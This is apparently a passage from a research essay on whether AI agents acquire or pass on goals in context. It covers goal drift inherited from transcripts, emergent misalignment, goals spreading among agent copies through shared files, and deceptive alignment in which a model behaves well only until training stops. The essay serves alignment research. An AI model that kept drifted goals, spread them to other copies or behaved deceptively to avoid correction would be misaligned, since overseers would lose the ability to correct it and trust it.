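*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with models released in 2025. Under pressure alone, none of the newer models drifted noticeably over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, with the transcript of its drift in context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently across the experiments. A model can therefore pick up a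 pattern of behaviour from the transcript of another model with entirely different weights.

The goal reversal test is the nearest thing in this work to devaluation. An agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and the researchers then rewrote the original prompt to make low emissions the goal, leaving the transcript of earlier trades in place. GPT and Gemini models reliably switched, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason before answering. Without that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, and so did Qwen3-235B.

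In those two cases, the behaviour continued after the instruction was gone, but only while the transcript still contained a record of it. The test also could not distinguish a desire for profit from a habit of buying certain shares. Nor could Menon and colleagues tell whether the models had missed the change of prompt or had noticed it and carried on. A stronger test would offer the agent a kind of asset that does not appear in the transcript and check whether the agent used it to make money.

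### Bad examples and shifting beliefs

Examples in the context can also change how a model behaves on topics they don't mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, a term they first used for models fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice about finance or extreme sports and then asked it 64 other questions. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's replies to earlier prompts, and in the other, the same words appeared as documents to consult.

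With the documents, the model gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time. With the earlier replies, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The gap remained when the team kept only the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. Asking the model to continue in the same style raised the rate for the financial documents from 0 to 68 per cent. Several other leading models showed no gap.

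This is the clearest example of a selected disposition. Eight pieces of bad financial advice contain almost no information about how to answer a philosophy question, so the content of the model's answer must come from its weights. The context also contained no rewards, so the model could not have learned from feedback to give harmful answers. Its answers depended on whether it treated the text as behaviour to continue.

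Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured slower changes. They asked models for their positions, had them debate or read at length, and then asked again. The debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that raise safety concerns, while the reading consisted of political texts of up to 80,000 words. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a particular tool implied a position. The changes, in per cent, were:

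| Model | Stated position after debate | Tool choice after debate | Stated position after reading | Tool choice after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |

In persuasive conversations, models' stated positions shifted early, while their tool choices changed more as the conversations went on. But a model's beliefs can change without its goals changing. An agent that wants to help its user will recommend something different if an article persuades it that the old recommendation was harmful. Geng and colleagues' moral questions come closer to measuring goals, because an answer to a dilemma shows what the model gives weight to. However, the model had probably seen both sides of the argument in training, so if it switches sides, the conversation seems more likely to have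 selected an existing disposition than to have created a new value.

### What remains when the context ends

The simplest test of whether a state persists is to start a new conversation. Schulz and Scheuber call a state in-context if it disappears when this happens and lasting if it survives, which requires it to be in the weights. They point out that a memory file that a system writes for itself and reads at every start is still text, so a proper fresh start leaves it out. By this standard, nothing an in-context learner acquires can be lasting.

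However, deployed agents often start a session with their saved files, so an aim can outlive a conversation without being in the weights, provided that each session passes it on. If an agent's notes preserve an aim from one session to the next with probability 0.95, the chance that it survives 50 sessions is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. To last much longer, the aim would have to make the agent more likely to write it down again. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) shows how an agent could keep recording an aim. The program lets an agent go on thinking between messages and add its thoughts to a running log, with no checklist unless the agent makes one, so an aim it sets for itself on Monday can be part of its input on Tuesday.

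The form in which an agent stores its experience may matter more than the content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four systems that improve by saving past experience while the model's weights stay frozen. Some of this experience was saved as full records of earlier attempts, and some was condensed into short lessons. They tampered with each kind and checked whether performance changed, using 13 models and nine environments.

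Removing the raw records or swapping them for irrelevant ones made performance much worse on most tasks, while tampering with the lessons usually had little effect. In one system that stored only lessons, deleting them hurt performance, but replacing their text with strings of symbols made almost no difference. Larger models showed the same pattern. If aims behave like lessons, a line such as "always keep a reserve of credits" in a summary might have little effect on an agent's behavior, while a full transcript of an agent hoarding credits might have a large one. The inherited drift that Menon and colleagues found is quite consistent with this. But Zhao and colleagues tested advice about tasks, and a model may respond quite differently to a note that reads like an instruction.

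Most tests of agents clear everything between tasks, so they can't show whether goals build up from one task to the next. *No Reset* (Froger et al., 2026) instead uses sequences of tasks in which the conversation, files and earlier mistakes carry over. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) reports that agents that did well on separate tasks became noticeably less reliable in these sequences. Training on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on new kinds of task. These results show that accumulated state affects competence, but not that goals accumulate. The training method may matter more for goals, because an outer loop that rewards performance over a sequence of tasks lengthens the trial and so favours learners that do things in one task to help with the next.

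Developers also have good reasons to let agents keep their state. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared five research agents with and without persistent state and found that persistence on average sped up the search for good solutions in all five, though by very different amounts. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analysis tasks, a reset helped agents whose accumulated work was poor and hurt those whose work was good. Resets can also go wrong. *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks* (Zava, 2026) quotes an October 2026 entry in which OpenAI reported that an agent took up an unrelated malicious email task after a reset, although it never ran the scripts it wrote.

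### From one instance to many

Developers often run many copies of a model at once, and the copies may share files. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a rare goal in one copy could then spread to the others. Suppose nearly all copies care only about doing well on their current task, and one starts to pursue an ambitious long-term goal. The cause could be chance, an unusually ambitious task, or the copy's realization that nobody was giving out the reward it wanted. That copy would have a reason to recruit others, which it could do through memory files, chat channels or shared code. A copy that wants only a high score on its current task has less reason to spread or defend its motive. Ambitious goals might therefore come to dominate even if they almost never arise on their own.

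If a copy of a model has acquired a goal, k other copies read what it writes, and each adopts the goal with probability p, it passes the goal to kp others on average. With 20 readers and a 1 per cent chance of adoption, kp is 0.2, and a goal that arises by accident in one copy reaches an average of 1.25 copies in total, including the first. With 500 readers and the same chance of adoption, kp is 5 and the goal can spread widely.

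The argument's least certain assumption is that p stays well above zero. A copy that reads about a goal may ignore it or follow its own instructions. It may even report the author, and Redwood Research itself expects reward-seeking copies to inform on one another when doing so benefits them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, harmful text had almost no effect when it appeared as a document, but Gemini followed the same text when it appeared as a record of behaviour to continue. Geng and colleagues found that one model arguing with another could change GPT-5's stated position 72.7 per cent of the time. A goal therefore seems more likely to spread through a shared log of past actions or a persuasive colleague than through a document that describes it.

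Redwood Research describes its analysis as speculative and suggests an experiment in which a team of testers would control a small, possibly random, fraction of an AI system's actions and try to cause a safety failure elsewhere in the system. This would test whether a goal can spread, but not how often one arises. The argument also applies to a disposition already in the weights, which could spread just as well as a new goal once one unusual context brought it out.

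### If the weights fix every response

A sceptic can object to all talk of goals forming in context. Write h for everything in the model's input so far. The model chooses its next action from a distribution

π_θ(a | h),

and fixed weights θ fix this distribution for every possible h. The response to a thousand-step history was settled before the first step. On this view the context forms nothing, and only determines which part of a finished function we get to see. The counter's preference for the left arm after three clues in favour of left was there from the start, as part of a rule that also covers every other set of clues.

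Several findings support the objection. Gemini's misaligned answers to unrelated questions must have come mostly from its weights. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compared models trained on the same problems with different objectives. Tests of what the models had inferred about their situation gave similar results across objectives, but their decisions differed, so training had determined how they used the information from the context. A small language model behaved like a planner that looks ahead to the end when the researchers fine-tuned it to maximize the final outcome, and like a rule that looks one step ahead when they rewarded single steps.

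Schulz and Scheuber add a reason to doubt that unusual behaviour in context reflects a new internal state. In an earlier experiment, GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a trauma and lower again after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber showed the texts to three models from other developers and asked how a human reader would score. The models predicted the size and direction of both changes. GPT-4 could therefore have been continuing familiar kinds of text. An agent that starts hoarding resources halfway through a story-like transcript could be doing the same.

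The trouble with the objection is that it proves too much. Ordinary reinforcement learning is also a fixed function from experience to behaviour, as Beck and colleagues' definition makes explicit. If U is the rule that updates the weights and θ₀ is their starting value, an agent that learns by training acts according to

π_{U(θ₀, h)}(a).

Training also assigns a response to every history once U, θ₀ and the random seed are fixed. If a fixed mapping rules out new goals, then training can't produce them either, and if brains follow physical laws, neither can growing up. Whether the history changes weights or activations therefore can't by itself determine whether new goals can form.

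It makes more sense to ask how much of the agent's goal comes from its history of actions and rewards. In Laskin and colleagues' room with the invisible key and door, identifying the current task among 6,561 possibilities takes log₂ 6,561, or about 12.7 bits. None of those bits are in the weights, so the agent has to get them from its history. The sceptic about acquired values is therefore right that the agent's way of using rewards to choose a goal is not new, but the goal itself is.

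Showing that a model has a persisting aim would require stronger evidence. Researchers could give two identical copies of a model different histories, then remove the instructions and make the old rewards worthless. Because the copies differ only in their histories, any stable difference in what they pursue must come from those histories. If each copy also found new ways to reach its own outcome when the familiar way was no longer available, calling the two outcomes different goals would predict the copies' behaviour better than calling them habits. The drift experiments do not test this fully, and their results so far look more like habits. A list of the responses in θ would not help much in predicting what the copies do, because even 100 pulls on a two-armed bandit can produce 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, different records. A developer who tests a model before deployment sees its responses to only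 a tiny sample of these records, and the model may itself write part of the untested ones.

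## How far these systems can stand in for learned optimizers in general

Few people worry about a bandit network with 48 memory units, but alignment researchers study such networks because they hope their findings will also hold for larger systems that run their own optimization processes. Biologists have a similar hope when they experiment on mice and fruit flies, and philosophers have worked out what must be true for such findings to generalize.

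The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) distinguishes the range of species an organism can represent from the feature it represents in them. A surrogate, such as a rat standing in for a human patient, must respond to manipulations as its target would, but only in the process under study. The entry also describes the philosopher Lorenzo Sartori's view that researchers must justify inferences from surrogate to target case by case. Rabbits once served as pregnancy tests because they were sensitive to human hormones, but this did not make them models of human reproduction in general.

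How similar a bandit network must be to a larger system depends on the claim being generalized. One example of any size is enough to show that training can produce a learning procedure no programmer wrote. The claim that varied tasks make such procedures more likely applies to the larger system only if variety affects it in the same direction. A claim about how often training produces the wrong objective requires the two systems to be much more alike, because the frequency depends on the tasks, the data and the training method.

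AI researchers now use "model organism" to mean a model studied in place of another. *On model organisms*, a 2026 forum post, distinguishes normally trained models, "knockouts" that skip part of the usual training, and "disease models" engineered to misbehave. It expresses doubt that disease models are very representative of a deceptive model that arises naturally. RL² networks are better in this respect because researchers choose the tasks and the reward but leave the inner objective to training. However, *Three types of model organism* argues that models built to be as bad as possible have an advantage, since a safety technique that works on them should also work on the real system, which ought to be easier to handle. A bandit network is easier to handle than the real system, so a technique's success on it gives no such assurance.

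### What small networks offer and what they lack

The experimenters wrote the reward for the easy bandit themselves and can calculate that the best possible learner averages about 89.4 coins. They can also compare a small transformer's entire weight matrices with those of a known algorithm. A language model usually goes through several training stages with different objectives, and for most of its tasks nobody knows the best possible score.

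Small networks also take little enough compute to train that researchers can repeat the training many times with one factor changed. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 12 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then retrained copies of each on eight possible goals, producing 108 agents with known training histories. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and found that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. When two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

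Controls of this kind matter for language models too. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on maths solutions with the final answer in a box. The model then boxed 10.3 per cent of its answers to other questions. The rate was 94.5 per cent when every training answer began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer. An irrelevant sentence in the same place produced a rate of 62.5 per cent, which they cannot explain, so the stated reason may not account for the whole increase. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. One trained network is therefore weak evidence even about other networks of the same size.

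These systems differ seriously from the learned optimizers they stand in for, though. Most in-context reinforcement learners exist because researchers trained for them, so they are poor evidence of how often inner learners appear when nobody trains for them. An RL² agent also receives its reward as an input, while a deployed assistant mostly has to infer from its users' words whether it has succeeded. The smaller agent therefore avoids much of the inference that could go wrong in the assistant.

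Horizons are also short. Lin and colleagues stopped at three episodes per task because the whole history had to fit into 32,768 tokens. A commenter on *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, a forum post about Laskin and colleagues' work, argued that an agent that can learn only from what fits in its context will fail in large, random environments. They expected in-context reinforcement learning to add "a rounding error" to what ordinary training provides. Longer contexts and saved files weaken this argument, but they also make deployed agents less like those in the short trials that researchers have studied most closely.

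### Three conditions a bandit network fails

The largest gap concerns deception. Hubinger and colleagues explain what follows if any of their three conditions for it fails.

| Condition | If it fails | RL² bandit network |
|---|---|---|
| Its objective extends across weight updates | It has no reason to influence the updates, so it pursues its own objective at once | Fails: its memory resets after each trial, and training never rewards anything later |
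| It has some model of the base objective and of being selected for it | It has no reason to give up anything in the current episode | Fails: its input contains only pulls and payoffs |
| It expects the threat of modification to end | It gains nothing from temporary good behaviour | Fails: nothing in its input or its task concerns modification |

A system may not need to be very sophisticated to learn about selection. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a fairly modest system could learn the effects of weight updates like any other regularity in its surroundings, without an explicit model of the training algorithm. A more capable system could work out its situation from its input, as in their example of a stock forecaster that receives data on current AI technology. Language models' training data includes a large amount of text about AI training, so they are much closer to meeting this condition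 than any bandit network.

Experimenters could imitate the conditions in a small task. For example, they could use Hubinger and colleagues' robot, which can go to corner A or corner B, and put all five of its episodes into a single RL² trial. Each visit to B would earn 1, but if the robot visited B in either of the first two episodes, the environment would force it to A for the rest of the trial. Going to B immediately would earn 1 in total, while waiting would earn 3, so the outer loop would favour a robot that goes to A twice and then to B. This would look like deception, but the robot's objective would match the training reward, because the experimenters rewarded visits to B. The experiment could show that a small network can time its behaviour in this way, but not whether training that rewards A can produce a network that aims for B and waits.

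A small agent with the wrong objective will behave incorrectly as soon as it faces a training task where its objective and the right one call for different behavior, and the outer loop can then correct it. A model that meets all three conditions for deception would behave correctly on the same task. Correcting small agents is therefore no evidence that the same training would correct a deceptive model.

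### Language models that copy their own attempts

Even for questions that don't involve deception, findings about how bandit networks use rewards apply to language models only if language models use rewards in a similar way. Kwon and colleagues' October 2026 paper, also listed as *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*, is the main evidence that they don't. Its tests with a fixed set of attempts covered three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-4B and Qwen-3.5-9B) and three commercial ones (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite). Besides running experiments with false scores, the team measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B copied earlier attempts. For each coding problem, they put ten attempts in the prompt, sampled 500 new programs, and counted a new program as a copy if it had the same structure as one of the ten.

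| What the prompt contains | Copies of the worst attempt | Copies of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this attempt's score reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, with this attempt moved to the end | 3.2% | 13.2% |

The model's output matched one of the ten attempts 16.3 per cent of the time when it was shown only the problem, and 34.3 per cent of the time when it was also shown the attempts without scores. True scores moved copying only slightly in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. The largest change that scores made to an attempt's probability was about 14 per cent of the change from simply showing the worst attempt. When every attempt had a score of zero, the model copied one of them about 27 per cent of the time, compared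 with 30.5 per cent under true scores. An instruction to try something different had almost no effect.

The contents of the model's past attempts mattered little as long as they addressed the right problem. On one coding benchmark, the average reward was 0.245 when the prompt contained the model's own past programs, 0.243 when the lines of those programs were scrambled, and 0.122 when the programs were written for a different problem.

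The last row of the table is hard to explain by imitation alone. Moving the best attempt to the end more than quadrupled the copying of it, but moving the worst one there made little difference. The model may have used the scores, or it may have recognized good code without them. The earlier count, in which true scores rarely beat both kinds of false ones, treated ties as no effect of reward, so it could not detect an effect on problems that a model solved fully whatever the scores. Kwon and colleagues also did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters, or models trained specifically for in-context reinforcement learning.

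Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*. They showed each model eight of its own outputs with scores and measured how this changed the probability of each output. In five open models, the rank correlation between an output's score and its change in probability ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 on the reading test DROP and from 0.52 to 0.74 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Shuffling the scores brought the correlation to within 0.03 of zero, which they regard as evidence that the scores cause the effect.

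This control is hard to interpret. A model that follows the numbers in its prompt should favour whichever outputs have high numbers after the shuffle, so a correlation calculated with the shuffled scores should have stayed positive. Kaneko and Baldwin also listed the outputs in ascending order of score, so the best one came last, the position that made such a difference in Kwon and colleagues' experiment. A rank correlation also measures how consistent an effect is, not how large, so a very small effect can produce a high correlation.

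*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* suggests how rewards could help even a model that mostly imitates. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent accuracy at sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, using only its own answers and feedback on them. In the successful method, a program outside the model kept only the correct answers in the prompt. When the wrong answers stayed in, the model did not learn effectively with the simplest version of the method. The rewards were essential, but much of their effect came from determining which answers the model would imitate.

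Studies of the models' internals also provide evidence. Song and colleagues examined 2,048 attention heads (the units that determine which parts of the context the model draws on) in Qwen3-32B. In 29.1 per cent of them, attention to a response correlated significantly with its reward, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. But good and bad responses also differ in their text, so these heads may be responding to quality rather than reward. Demircan and colleagues provide better evidence, because their interventions on Llama changed the model's choices.

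Training on several episodes per task may make language models more like the small agents. After such training, Lin and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 55 per cent of the time in its third episode in an unfamiliar maze, compared with 45 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 22 per cent before either kind of training. In Mastermind it succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 27 per cent before training. Jiang and colleagues report gains of 11 to 19 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks. These models learn from observations such as walls and dead ends as well as from success, so we can't tell from their scores how much they use the reward itself. They are still the closest counterparts of an RL² bandit network. Findings about how such a network weighs its rewards probably do not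 apply to a language model that hasn't had this training and is given a list of scored attempts in its prompt.

### The dispute over Algorithm Distillation

Laskin and colleagues' transformer falls between the two, because the outer loop trained it to imitate agents that were learning. Commenters on alignment forums disagreed about what it showed. One called it a proof of concept of a powerful mesa-optimizer, and therefore evidence that current architectures could easily be inner misaligned. Another objected that the usual worry is a model that gives up reward in early episodes to gain more later, and that the experiments provided no evidence of this. A third saw further evidence that models trained to imitate agents can act like agents, but no evidence that a model trained as a tool will suddenly develop an agent inside it.

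*Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* doubts that the transformer learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm. In the dark room, the goal is one of 81 squares and stays fixed for the whole trial, so a simple rule is enough: if an earlier episode ended in a reward, return to where it ended, and otherwise wander. The post suggests that a network trained only on experts failed because experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no failures from which the network could learn to respond differently. According to the post, a transformer trained in the dark room that could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes would be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer.

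This explanation fits the dark room well but seems less adequate for the ten-armed bandit, where the arms that were good at test had been bad in training. When payoffs are random, one reward doesn't identify the best arm, so a network that does nearly as well as a bandit algorithm must be combining many results, though this is still a narrow skill.

The claim about misalignment also requires an inner objective that differs from the base objective, and none of the experiments found one. The outer loop selected for accurate predictions of learning agents, and the resulting network behaved like a learning agent. If the goal in the dark room moved after each success, a network with the simple rule would keep returning to an empty square. An observer could mistake this poor method for a wrong objective. Algorithm Distillation is a proof of concept for a learned learner, but inner misalignment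 would need a further demonstration.

### Retraining with a reward that developers trust

Jan Leike doubts that the failures he describes in *What is inner alignment?* would greatly surprise people who have worked on meta-reinforcement learning. He thinks the most important milestone for the field would be failures that do surprise machine learning practitioners. He proposes fixing the familiar kind by retraining the model on the new tasks with a trusted reward. To do this, developers have to notice that the tasks have changed and evaluate the model reliably. Where mistakes would be serious, they also need safe exploration, because the model has to act on the new tasks before retraining has corrected it. If the reward comes from a model of human feedback, that model has to be updated for the new tasks too.

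The proposal also assumes that good performance on the new tasks means the objective is now right. The colour and shape bandit shows how this can fail. Suppose the network scores each arm as

a × colour + b × shape,

and only shape pays. In the original tasks, the paying arm shows (1, 1) and the other shows (0, 0), so the network chooses correctly if a + b > 0. In the new tasks the paying arm shows (0, 1) and the other shows (1, 0), so it needs b > a. Retraining on the new tasks alone could produce a = −1 and b = 0. Such a network has learned to avoid colour. It earns 99 coins on the new tasks but chooses the empty arm when the original ones return. If retraining includes both kinds, the two conditions together imply that b is positive and larger in size than a, so every paying arm outscores every empty one. In this example, Leike's remedy works if developers keep the old tasks in the mix.

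Real networks can retain more of their earlier training. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents still valued features of their first goal after further training on a second goal, even when those features were irrelevant to the second goal. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents' existing preference for it led them to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

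Choosing the retraining tasks is also difficult. In the grid worlds of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), training on randomly varied environments still produced agents with the wrong goal. Methods that selected environments by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible one, were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy. Developers should therefore look for tasks on which the model does badly. This is much easier in a grid world, where they can calculate the best score, than with a language model.

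A successful correction also may not last. De la Fuente and Conmy found that fine-tuning on harmless data could erase a desirable behaviour from earlier training while leaving the model's abilities intact. A model that met all three conditions for deception would do well on the retraining tasks and keep its objective. Leike's proposal is a reasonable remedy for the mistakes of a colour-following bandit network, but evidence that it works there would not extend to a deceptive model.

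### A study that could carry over

Researchers could directly test whether findings about small agents carry over to language models by training both on the same tasks. In one possible design, each trial is a bandit with two arms and 20 pulls, and every pull reveals the arm's colour and its payoff. Usually only the bright arm pays. Researchers would vary q, the fraction of training trials in which the dull arm pays instead. Setting q to 0, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent would take colour from a perfectly reliable cue to a useless one.

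The small agents would be RL² networks, trained about 50 times for each value of q because single runs can differ so much. The language model would be an open model with about 8 billion parameters, trained by Lin and colleagues' method on a written version of the task, perhaps five times for each value. A copy without this training would serve as a comparison.

After training, the researchers would show every network the same fixed record of eight pulls and measure how likely it is to choose each arm next. They would then change one thing at a time: which arm gave the reward, which arm was bright, or how often each arm appeared in the record. The resulting shifts in probability measure how much the choice depends on reward, colour and repetition. Because the record is fixed, a network's own earlier choices cannot distort the comparison. Before training the language model, the researchers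 would use the small networks to predict the value of q at which reward begins to matter more than colour, and publish that prediction.

If the trained language model switched from following colour to following reward near the predicted value, whether the prompt described slot machines or rival suppliers, that would be evidence against the view that small agents are irrelevant. If it still followed colour at values where the small networks had switched, or if the switch depended on the prompt's wording, that would be evidence against applying this kind of finding from small networks to language models. The same measurements bear on the dispute about imitation. If reward had a larger effect than repetition in the untrained copy, that would be evidence against Kwon and colleagues' account. If repetition had the larger effect even after training, that would be evidence against treating such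 models as reinforcement learners.
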